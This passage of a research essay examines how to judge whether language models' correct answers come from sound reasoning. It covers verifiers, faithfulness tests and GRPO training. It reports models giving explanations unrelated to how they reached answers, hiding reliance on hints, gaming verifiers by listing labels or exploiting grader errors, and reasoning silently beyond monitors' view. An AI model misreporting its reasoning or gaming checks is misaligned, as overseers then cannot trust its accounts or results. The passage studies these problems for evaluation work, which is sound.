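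They also compared three much smaller detectors. The model that marked solutions against a rubric had an F1 of 0.693, a small general model given only a description of the six types had 0.549, and a process reward model had 0.381. These scores are hard to judge without knowing how common unsound solutions were in the comparison. If 35% were unsound, as in the 859 answers above, a detector that flagged every solution would score 0.52.

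The rubric model's lead is evidence that problem-specific criteria help, but some of that lead may come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the rubrics and supplied the marks that the model was trained on. Even among the solutions that the rubric model gave 10 out of 10, 17.6% were unsound.

Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that even GPT-4o was poor at detecting solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning, based on a test set of 453 items. Newer models are better judges, though most recent tests use proofs, where there may be no final answer to compare. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge proofs of competition problems without seeing a reference solution. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, so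 tossing a coin would score 50%. Average scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.2's score fell by 27 points when the prompt demanded strict step-by-step checking, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Models also differ in how strict they are. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 91 of 103 correct proofs, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 27.

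Naik and colleagues describe two common ways in which judges accept a flawed proof. Sometimes the judge repeats the faulty step and finds nothing wrong with it. In other cases it works out the missing argument itself and gives the proof credit for it. Human markers who know a subject well can make the second mistake too. One prompt that Naik and colleagues tried uses this habit by asking the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

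Checking a proof is easier with a reference solution. Given one, Grayzel's three inexpensive judges matched human pass-or-fail decisions on 80% to 87% of 1,000 proofs. A judge that failed every proof would have matched 66%. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof raised agreement to 88%, but human markers had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed this test.

Ospanov and colleagues set a harder test by planting errors in otherwise correct solutions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a two-mark disagreement counts four times as much as a one-mark disagreement. The two experts scored 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and at most 0.53 without them. A solution that reaches the correct answer through unsound reasoning may be closer to these planted errors than to an ordinary failed proof, since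 its conclusion is true and much of its text can be right.

Reference solutions can be wrong as well. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions that a leading model had apparently failed on every attempt. In three sets drawn from public sources, they attributed only 4 of 152 failures to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions, or graders that marked correct answers wrong. A judge that relies on reference solutions will therefore sometimes reject good reasoning because the reference is wrong.

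### Formal proofs

A proof checker tests whether each step is valid, not whether it is convincing. If a model wrote its solution in the language of Lean, a widely used proof checker, it would have to prove that crossing out shared digits always works before using it as a general rule. It couldn't, because the rule is false. It could still prove validly that 16/64 = 1/4, for example by checking that 16 × 4 = 64 × 1.

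The model may need luck to find a proof, and it might submit thousands of failed attempts before one passes. But the checker would have rejected any attempt to prove something false, so the accepted result could not easily have been false. Like the bank teller, the model was lucky in finding the evidence.

However, the checker only checks the proof against the formal statement, which may differ from the original problem. Suppose someone translating the reflection problem into Lean makes the same mistake as the model and counts each of the three parts of a move as a whole move. The formal problem then has two full moves instead of six. Lean would accept a proof that the point started at (−7, −1). The proof would be valid, but its answer would be correct for the original problem only by luck.

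Smaller mismatches are easy to miss. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. Someone who understands both the original statement and the Lean version has to compare them, though this usually takes much less work than checking the proof.

Formal proof is already practical for some difficult problems. Grayzel notes that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that works in Lean, has reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But most mathematical writing is informal, and Naik and colleagues say that its variety and ambiguity still make it hard to translate automatically into formal language. A formal proof of an answer doesn't correct the mistakes in an earlier informal solution. If a Lean proof confirmed that the answer to the rhombus problem is 480, readers could rely on the number, but the first model would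 still have reached it through two mistakes.

### Which unsound solutions were lucky

The six types describe faults in a solution's text. Whether the answer was also lucky depends on how the same method would do on similar questions.

Numerical coincidences are the clearest cases of luck. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, but this method almost always fails on other fractions.

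"Outcome irrelevance" covers very different cases. The slip in the final check of the reflection problem was harmless, but Mang and colleagues also told their judge to include solutions in which two errors cancel, which can be pure luck.

A correct answer can be lucky when the reasoning contains an error that happens not to change it. In one problem from Wang and colleagues' study, the cube root of 2 is written as *a* + 1/(*b* + 1/(*c* + …)), where the letters stand for positive whole numbers, and the task is to find *b*. The correct answer is 3, the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, which is about 3.85. A model calculated this sum as 3.32 and also answered 3. An error of that size, 0.53, would change the whole-number part in about 53% of similar problems if their decimal parts were evenly spread.

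Another model misread the definition of a "superfactorial". The superfactorial of 4 is a tower of powers containing 24 copies of the number 24, but the model used only four. The question asked for the last digit, which is 6 for both towers because every even power of 24 ends in 6. For any starting number from 3 upwards, the height of the tower doesn't affect the last digit as long as it has at least two levels, so the same misreading would be harmless in other last-digit questions. The solution is still unsound, and the error would matter if the question asked how large the number was.

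A correct answer reached by inductive overgeneralisation is often lucky, but how lucky depends on how much evidence the model had. One problem in the challenge set asks for the last digit of the sum of row 2023 in a triangle of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 noticed that the sums of rows 1 and 21 end in the same digit, and concluded without proof that the last digits repeat every 20 rows. They do, because the sum of row *n* is 2^*n* − *n*. But the sums of rows 2 and 4 also end in the same digit, and the last digits don't repeat every two rows. If a single match was the models' only reason, they could easily have chosen the wrong pattern. If they had compared a long run of rows, their conclusion would have been much less lucky, though still unproved.

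When a solution doesn't mention a precondition, the method may be faulty or the written explanation may just be incomplete. A model that divides both sides of *x*² = 2*x* by *x* will find *x* = 2 and miss *x* = 0. If it always divides without checking that the divisor is nonzero, its correct answers to other equations are lucky whenever it could easily have been given one like this instead. But if *x* is given as positive, the division is valid, and the model may only have left out the reason.

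Unverified assumptions raise the same doubt. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, *f*(*x*) = *ax*² + *bx* + *c* stays between −1 and 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1, and the task is to find the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*|. The model assumed without explanation that *f*(0) = 1, *f*(1) = 1 and *f*(1/2) = −1, which gives *a* = 8, *b* = −8 and *c* = 1, for a total of 17. The model checked that this function stays within the limits but never showed that 17 is the largest possible total.

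The missing argument is short. For any such function,

- *a* = 2*f*(0) + 2*f*(1) − 4*f*(1/2)
- *b* = 4*f*(1/2) − 3*f*(0) − *f*(1)
- *c* = *f*(0).

Since each value of *f* is between −1 and 1, *a* and *b* must be between −8 and 8, and *c* between −1 and 1. The total is therefore at most 17. The values the model assumed are exactly those that make *a* as large as possible. The model may have chosen them for that reason, in which case its method was good but badly explained. It may also have copied them from a similar problem, in which case a small change to the question could have led to a wrong answer.

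Miracle steps are the hardest to classify. In one of Mang and colleagues' examples, a model solves a wrong equation, gets *x* = −827, and then writes *x* = 73, which is correct. When they tested answers given without working, the correct answer was among the 64 candidates for 83% of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They suggest that the model had memorised some of these answers. A correctly remembered answer can be grounded, as "Canberra" was, even if the working around it is nonsense. A correct guess would be lucky, but the written working could look the same.

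## Testing whether the reasoning produced the answer

Someone asks a model whether 1996 was a leap year. The model writes that 1996 is divisible by 4 but not by 100, and answers yes. A process grader would find nothing wrong. But the model may have chosen "yes" just because 96 is divisible by 4, and only then written the full argument. If so, it could wrongly choose "yes" for 1900 in the same way, even though its written reasoning about 1996 was correct.

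Chacón Sartori describes a student who gives the right answer while ignoring the teacher's sound explanation. The student has a good reason available but doesn't believe the answer because of it, so what philosophers call the *basing relation* is missing. Anthropic raises the same doubt about its own models, asking whether the steps they write are the ones they used to reach the answer or "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

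Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), this requires that the steps make a causal difference and that the conclusion depends on them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes information that passes from the question to the answer through the written reasoning from information that goes there directly. If the information takes the direct route, the reasoning may fully support the answer without having helped produce it.

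### A false account of a sound method

An answer can be grounded even when the model's stated reasoning is unfaithful. In 2025, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and mapped how these influenced one another. The model used two routes in parallel: one estimated the sum at about 92, while the other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

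When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

The model's explanation was false, but its answer wasn't lucky. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so combining the two routes gives the right sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. For example, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. The method's reliability depends on how accurate the estimates are, which the model's explanation about carrying the 1 doesn't affect.

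The researchers also found the feature for 6 + 9 active in other tasks. It helped the model complete a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the last digit depended on this feature. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes another unfamiliar but systematic method, in which three other models represent numbers as positions on a helix and add two numbers by combining their positions.

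### Cutting the reasoning short

An answer can't depend on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet. An assessor can therefore stop the model partway through its chain of thought and make it answer at once. If its answer after the first few lines matches the one it gives after the full chain, the model probably didn't need the rest. Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in 2023.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also trained *probes*, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. For comparison, they used another model to check whether the unfinished written reasoning had reached an answer.

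On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the forced answers and the probes matched the final answer long before the reader could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader improved as the text grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux questions and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, some of that model's reasoning may have come after it had settled on an answer.

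One of the easier questions asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before the model had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The answer may be well grounded even though the written reasoning looks like a performance, because remembering what a term means is a good way to answer.

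Another question was what a line of code prints in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 at first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions and corrected its answer. If its first answer had been right, the same check would have changed nothing, and a truncation test would have counted that step as unnecessary, even though the check would have made the answer safer by guarding against a mistake the model could easily have made.

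### Causal importance and sufficiency

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) turned the truncation test into a score called *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR). It measures how much, on average, the model's probability of giving its final answer differs when its reasoning is cut short rather than complete.

Suppose the reasoning has *n* tokens, and let *p*ₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after the first *k* of them. Then

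CIR = (1/*n*) × [JS(*p*₁, *p*ₙ) + JS(*p*₂, *p*ₙ) + … + JS(*p*ₙ, *p*ₙ)].

JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two probabilities *p* and *q* of giving a particular answer,

JS(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − (*H*(*p*) + *H*(*q*))/2,

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

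In a simplified example, we measure the probability only after each quarter of the reasoning. If it goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, the four divergences from 0.9 are 0.531, 0.531, 0.147 and 0, and the CIR is about 0.30. If it goes 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, the CIR is only 0.004, because the model was nearly as likely to give the answer after the first quarter as at the end.

The second score, *Sufficiency of Reasoning* or SR, measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give what remains to another model, the verifier, once with the question and once without it. If *q* is the question, *t*′ is the edited reasoning and *V* is the verifier's answer, then

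SR = 1 if *V*(*q*, *t*′) = *V*(*t*′), and 0 otherwise.

If the verifier's two answers match for seven solutions out of ten, the average SR is 0.7. Suppose a puzzle asks for a grid of numbers after several changes. Reasoning that consists of "apply each change in turn" would probably score 0, because the verifier can't identify the grid or the changes without the question. Reasoning that writes out the grid after every change would probably score 1.

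A low CIR is evidence that the model could have reached its answer without most of the reasoning it wrote. Yu and colleagues checked this by training a second version of a small model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the version without reasoning was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where either score was high, the version with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, another model's reasoning about a number puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from its instructions.

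But a low CIR doesn't always mean that the model had its answer before it started writing. Suppose it does the decisive calculation in the first 10 of 100 tokens, which raises the probability of its answer from 0.1 to 0.9, and uses the other 90 to check the result. Its CIR is about 0.05, although the calculation produced the answer. A low SR may mean only that the model wrote in shorthand that was useful to it but not to other readers. Neither score measures whether the answer was lucky. Claude's answer of 95 would have a CIR near zero if Claude wrote out the carrying method first but could already give 95 without it.

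High scores don't rule out luck either. A model might be unsure how to simplify 16/64 until it writes that it can cross out both sixes, leaving 1/4. The CIR would be high because the crossing-out produced the answer, and the SR would be 1 because anyone could read the answer off the reasoning. Yu and colleagues themselves call SR permissive, since reasoning can score well even with necessary steps missing.

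### Corrupting a step

An assessor can also put a mistake into the reasoning instead of removing it. Suppose a model is working out 4 × 12 + 7 and has written that 4 × 12 = 48. The assessor changes 48 to 58, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue. If the model answers 65, that is good evidence that it was using its written steps. If it answers 55, it either ignored the altered line or noticed the mistake.

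Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with questions that three small models had originally answered correctly. They used the school word problems in GSM8K, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from MMLU, and harder reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. These are the percentages of altered solutions that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
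|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, errors spread more often on tasks the models found harder. The alterations differed between the datasets, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, as they had done in GSM8K. Gemma then gave a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Its rate of 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the automatic scoring marked some correct answers wrong. Human readers who checked a random sample put the rate at 24%, still above the 15% they found for MMLU and the 0% for GSM8K.

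An answer that stays the same after the alteration is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu had a judge model separate the cases where Gemma silently ignored the mistake from those where it openly corrected it. The share classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's low figures may mean that it learned in training to check its work, which still involves using that work. A good reasoner would rely on its steps and notice when one was wrong, so a low rate of spreading errors can come from very good reasoning or from reasoning that had no effect. Jia and Mu add that a model that ignores the written steps may have a dependable internal shortcut, as Claude does for addition.

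### Asking for the answer alone

An even simpler test is to have the model answer without reasoning. When Yuan, Mang and colleagues did this with their small model in *Curing "Miracle Steps"*, the correct answer was among 64 high-probability candidates in 83% of the miracle-step cases, compared with 63% for other unsound solutions.

This suggests recall, because a model that remembers an answer doesn't need working to produce it. If the model remembered the answer but not how to derive it, we would expect a muddled derivation followed by the right number. But Yuan and colleagues describe the result as a correlation, and it could have other explanations. The problems with miracle steps may have had answers that were easier to guess, such as small whole numbers. The sample may also have been small. Annotators classified only 21 solutions as miracle steps, and in a group of about that size,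 a result of 83% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 94%.

The model might also have worked out some answers without writing anything down. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models tend to get better at answering without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. A correct direct answer is therefore weak evidence of recall when it comes from GPT-6 Astra, but somewhat better evidence when it comes from the much smaller model that Yuan and colleagues tested.

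The assessor can separate recall from silent calculation by changing the numbers and again forbidding written reasoning. A model that repeats the old answer was probably remembering it, but one that gives the new correct answer must have some way of working it out. Problems written after the model's training ended would also help.

### Planting a hint

The assessor can also ask the model the same question twice, first normally and then with a hint, such as a note that an expert chose option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced its answer, and the assessor checks whether the written reasoning includes the hint as a reason for choosing C.

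*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) traces this kind of test back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models often followed hints but gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason. According to Jia and Mu, those models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Whether the model switches its answer to match the hint matters more for judging luck than whether it mentions the hint. If the model chose C because of the hint, it would have chosen B if the hint had said B, so its answer is only as reliable as the hint. This is also true of a model that openly says "the expert chose C, so I will too", but if the model doesn't mention the hint, someone reading the solution wouldn't discover the problem. The test shows only how the model behaves when a hint is present, and its ordinary reasoning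 may be better. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and with a hint available the model may not need it.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports a related comparison across eight models and 200 factual questions. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question, the two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as two pieces supporting the same answer. This suggests that much of the text states what the model knows about the subject and has little to do with which answer it chooses. But two arguments can share nearly all their words and differ in one important "not", so a similarity measure could miss the part that decided the answer.

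### Tracing the computation

Except for the probes, the tests so far infer what happens inside a model from its outputs. Internal tracing examines the computation directly, then checks the result by changing parts of it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts that, besides the addition example, the researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku found cases where it invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given. They could see this in the map of its internal features but not in the text.

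Tracing can also support a model's explanation. In the same study, the researchers gave the model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and had it name one more symptom to ask about. Its answer was visual disturbances, and its stated reason was that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before the model wrote the word, and when the researchers suppressed them, the answer changed to decreased appetite. So the diagnosis given as the reason did influence the answer.

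Such tracing gives stronger evidence than reading the explanation, but Jia and Mu note that it takes a lot of work and covers only individual examples. The maps are also incomplete. In another experiment, the researchers had to change features far more than those features normally vary to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

### Correct actions with wrong explanations

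In the compiler experiments in Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding*, the model's chosen settings helped 72% of the time, but measurements supported its explanation only 41% of the time. He takes this mismatch as a sign that the model succeeded by luck.

For a program called jacobi-2d, the model recommended *vectorisation*, which makes the processor handle several numbers in one instruction. It predicted fewer *cache misses*, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The best version ran 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2% throughout. Chacón Sartori concludes that the success was lucky, which in Sosa's terms makes it accurate but not apt.

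In the addition case, Claude also gave a correct result with a false explanation, and the result wasn't lucky. A false explanation alone therefore can't establish luck. But Claude was wrong only about its own calculation, whereas the compiler model was wrong about the processor, and that difference could matter. If the model recommended vectorisation *because* it predicted fewer cache misses, it might recommend it for any program with many cache misses, including programs that vectorisation wouldn't speed up. Its success would then resemble that of the person whose defective match is lit by radiation.

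But the model may instead have learned from many examples that vectorisation speeds up programs like jacobi-2d, and added the story about cache misses afterwards. Its choice would then be as well grounded as Claude's sum, and the explanation would read the same. Chacón Sartori's theory supports this possibility, since he thinks the actions succeed because training has given the model genuine rules of thumb from decades of compiler practice. Succeeding through a good rule of thumb is a kind of ability. He allows that a human craftsman can act reliably without being able to explain why, and says that models are the opposite because they explain fluently without basing their actions on the explanation. That is a good reason to distrust the explanation, but the action may still have some other dependable basis.

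The 41% figure is also uncertain. An explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted, so a true explanation could be marked wrong if the effect was too small to detect. Chacón Sartori estimates that such problems could shift the figure by 10 to 15 percentage points.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence of luck. When Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could see, its average success rate was 33% with five rounds and 20% with ten. On one program it fell from 50% to zero, and on another it rose from zero to 40%. A dependable rule of thumb should give steadier results, although each run had only ten rounds, so chance may explain some of the variation. A more direct test would give the model some programs that vectorisation speeds up and similar ones that it doesn't, and compare its choices with random settings. If the model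 recommended vectorisation only where it helped, its success on jacobi-2d probably wasn't luck, even if it still gave the wrong reason.

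## What training on outcomes does with lucky answers

In ordinary RLVR, a solution that miscounts the reflections but still reaches the correct answer, (−7, −1), earns the full reward because the scoring program compares only final answers. The training algorithm then makes the whole solution more likely, including the miscount. How much harm this does depends on how often sound solutions earn the reward and whether the same mistake keeps leading to correct answers.

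### How group-relative training works

Many developers use an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, it works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward *r*ᵢ, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm calculates each attempt's *advantage*, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*)/*s*, where *m* is the group's mean reward and *s* is its standard deviation.
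4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely.

Some other methods train a second model to predict how well an attempt should do. *Part I* (2025) explains that GRPO doesn't need one because it compares each attempt with the rest of its group.

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and if seven are correct, each has only +0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly. This helps when the rare success is a real solution, but on a very hard question it may well be a fluke.

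*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that all the tokens in an attempt share the same advantage. So the algorithm can't reward the good steps within an attempt and penalise the bad ones.

### Why sound reasoning usually gains

Wen and colleagues proved that GRPO can still favour sound reasoning. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, *α* the chance that a sound attempt ends in a correct answer, and *β* the chance that an unsound one does. They assume that *α* is greater than *β* and that the group of attempts is large and contains both correct and wrong answers.

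The mean reward is then *μ* = *pα* + (1 − *p*)*β*, and the standard deviation is *σ* = √(*μ*(1 − *μ*)). Subtracting the mean from each success rate gives the average advantages:

- Sound attempts: (*α* − *μ*)/*σ* = (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*
- Unsound attempts: (*β* − *μ*)/*σ* = −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

Since *α* is greater than *β*, the average is positive for sound attempts and negative for unsound ones. Each update therefore makes sound reasoning more likely on average, even though nobody checks the reasoning.

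Suppose 30% of attempts are sound, sound attempts succeed 90% of the time, and unsound ones succeed 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the average advantage is +1.00 for sound attempts and −0.43 for unsound ones. But every correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.41)/0.49 = +1.20, whether it was sound or not. Training discourages unsound reasoning only because most unsound attempts fail. Of every 41 correct answers, 14 come from unsound attempts, so about a third of the attempts that GRPO reinforces contain bad reasoning.

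The theorem is about averages over many attempts, but real groups are often small. If only 1% of attempts at a hard question are sound, a group of eight has a 92% chance of containing no sound attempt. If unsound attempts succeed 5% of the time, about a third of those groups will contain a correct answer, and GRPO will reinforce it because the group has nothing better to compare it with.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves on the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO. They used a judge model to check the reasoning throughout training. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the start, and within 20 steps the model was also producing sound solutions more often on AIME problems that weren't in the training set.

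They also collected solutions from different stages of training and taught fresh copies of the original model to imitate them. Copies trained on later solutions did better on new problems, and those trained on the final model's solutions nearly matched that model. This was true even of later solutions the judge had marked unsound, so many of those probably contained small errors in otherwise useful arguments.

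### When a shortcut earns more

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. A model may start with false beliefs or biases that happen to lead to correct answers, and training will then strengthen them. They suspect this is why an early DeepSeek reasoning model mixed languages and produced output that was hard to read.

A shortcut can also spread while the assumption still holds. Suppose 30% of attempts are sound and succeed 90% of the time, as before. Another 5% use a shortcut that always earns the reward, and the remaining 65% succeed about 14% of the time. Unsound attempts still succeed 20% of the time overall, so the theorem applies and sound reasoning becomes more common. But the shortcut has an average advantage of +1.20, compared with +1.00 for sound reasoning, so it grows faster. Once the overall success rate passes 90%, sound attempts do worse than average, and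 further training makes them less likely.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, observed a shortcut spreading in this way. Their puzzles describe trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the rule gives the right label for each train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the labels (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound, and so on). Strictly, such a list is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, because it isn't a general rule. When the researchers trained a model with this checker, the shortcut appeared partway through training and kept spreading.

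Among models that were already public, GPT-5 and others that Helff and colleagues classed as trained with RLVR used the shortcut, while GPT-4o and others they classed as trained without RLVR never did. The shortcut appeared 458 times in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 times in the easier half. This fits the theorem, since models find the real rule less often on hard puzzles, while listing the labels works as well as on easy ones.

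Lucky answers are therefore more dangerous in training when the model can repeat the luck. Gupta and Joshi (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of imperfect graders. Random grading errors mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to exploit an error that depends on what it writes. In one controlled experiment, the grader wrongly accepted any response containing "python", and the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

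A correct blind guess is more like a random error. Reinforcing it may teach the model the answer to that one question, but the next blind guess will still usually be wrong. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64, however, is a method the model can reuse. If the training questions were mostly fractions for which the trick works, the model would learn the trick.

### When every answer is correct

If all the attempts in a GRPO group are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then provides no training signal, however bad some of the reasoning is.

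This happened in the run by Wen and colleagues. After 400 steps, the model gave the correct answer almost every time on most of the questions it had mastered. But for the median question among these, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct solutions. The true share of sound solutions may be higher. If the judge was as strict as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the tests by Mang and colleagues, a 70% acceptance rate would mean that about 84% were sound. Either way, rewards for final answers could no longer improve the reasoning in the rest.

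Harder questions would restore the training signal if the remaining bad habits produced wrong answers on them. For example, a developer could add equations where dividing by *x* loses a solution. Adding more questions where the bad habit does no harm wouldn't help.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

Yu and colleagues studied whether training makes models use their reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much the answer depends on the written reasoning (causal importance) and whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone (sufficiency). Causal importance fell for 19 of the 40 kinds, and sufficiency fell for 17.

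Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller improvements. Tasks on which the model had used its reasoning before training were more likely to end with high causal importance. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out the equations of lines and calculated where they met. On puzzles about rearranging a grid of numbers, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

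The formula for the average advantages offers an explanation. If a model can solve a puzzle without using its written reasoning, attempts with sound reasoning succeed no more often than attempts with vague or faulty reasoning. Then *α* − *β* is zero, so both average advantages are zero and training doesn't push the model towards sound reasoning. Its answers may still be well grounded, since it may have learned a dependable method that it doesn't write out.

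### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using rewards assigned at random. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

The theorem doesn't predict this. If every attempt has the same chance of a reward, *α* equals *β*, and the rewards favour neither sound nor unsound reasoning. The gain must come from something else in the algorithm, the model or the test, and researchers disagree about what.

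*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of uninformative rewards to clipping, a limit that GRPO places on how much a token's probability can change in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping can therefore strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote its solutions as computer code, without running it, and those solutions were more often correct. With uninformative rewards, the share of solutions written this way rose from 65% to over 90%.

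Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen model was remembering the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, a similar-sized model from Meta, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model could not complete any of the problems published later. Wu and colleagues then trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems that it couldn't have seen. Rewarding correct answers improved its performance steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

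Much of the apparent gain may also have come from how the questions were formatted. Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen model did much better without the standard chat formatting that researchers had used to measure its starting score. Training partly taught the model to handle that formatting.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also supports the memory explanation by tracing changes inside the model. However, it treats questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as ones whose answers had leaked into its training data. That assumes part of what it needs to show, because a model could also start getting a question right by learning to solve it.

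Chen and colleagues dispute both main explanations. They calculate that clipping is too weak to provide a useful training signal by itself, though it does make a model's outputs more predictable. They also found that random rewards improved models in the Llama and QwQ families, which is hard to explain by memorization of the test alone. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. They also note that the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

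The evidence for memory seems strong for this model on this test, but it doesn't explain the gains Chen and colleagues saw elsewhere. Either way, a higher score after training doesn't show that the rewards taught the model to reason. A developer can check whether they did by repeating the training with random rewards and testing both models on new problems.

### How far the findings conflict

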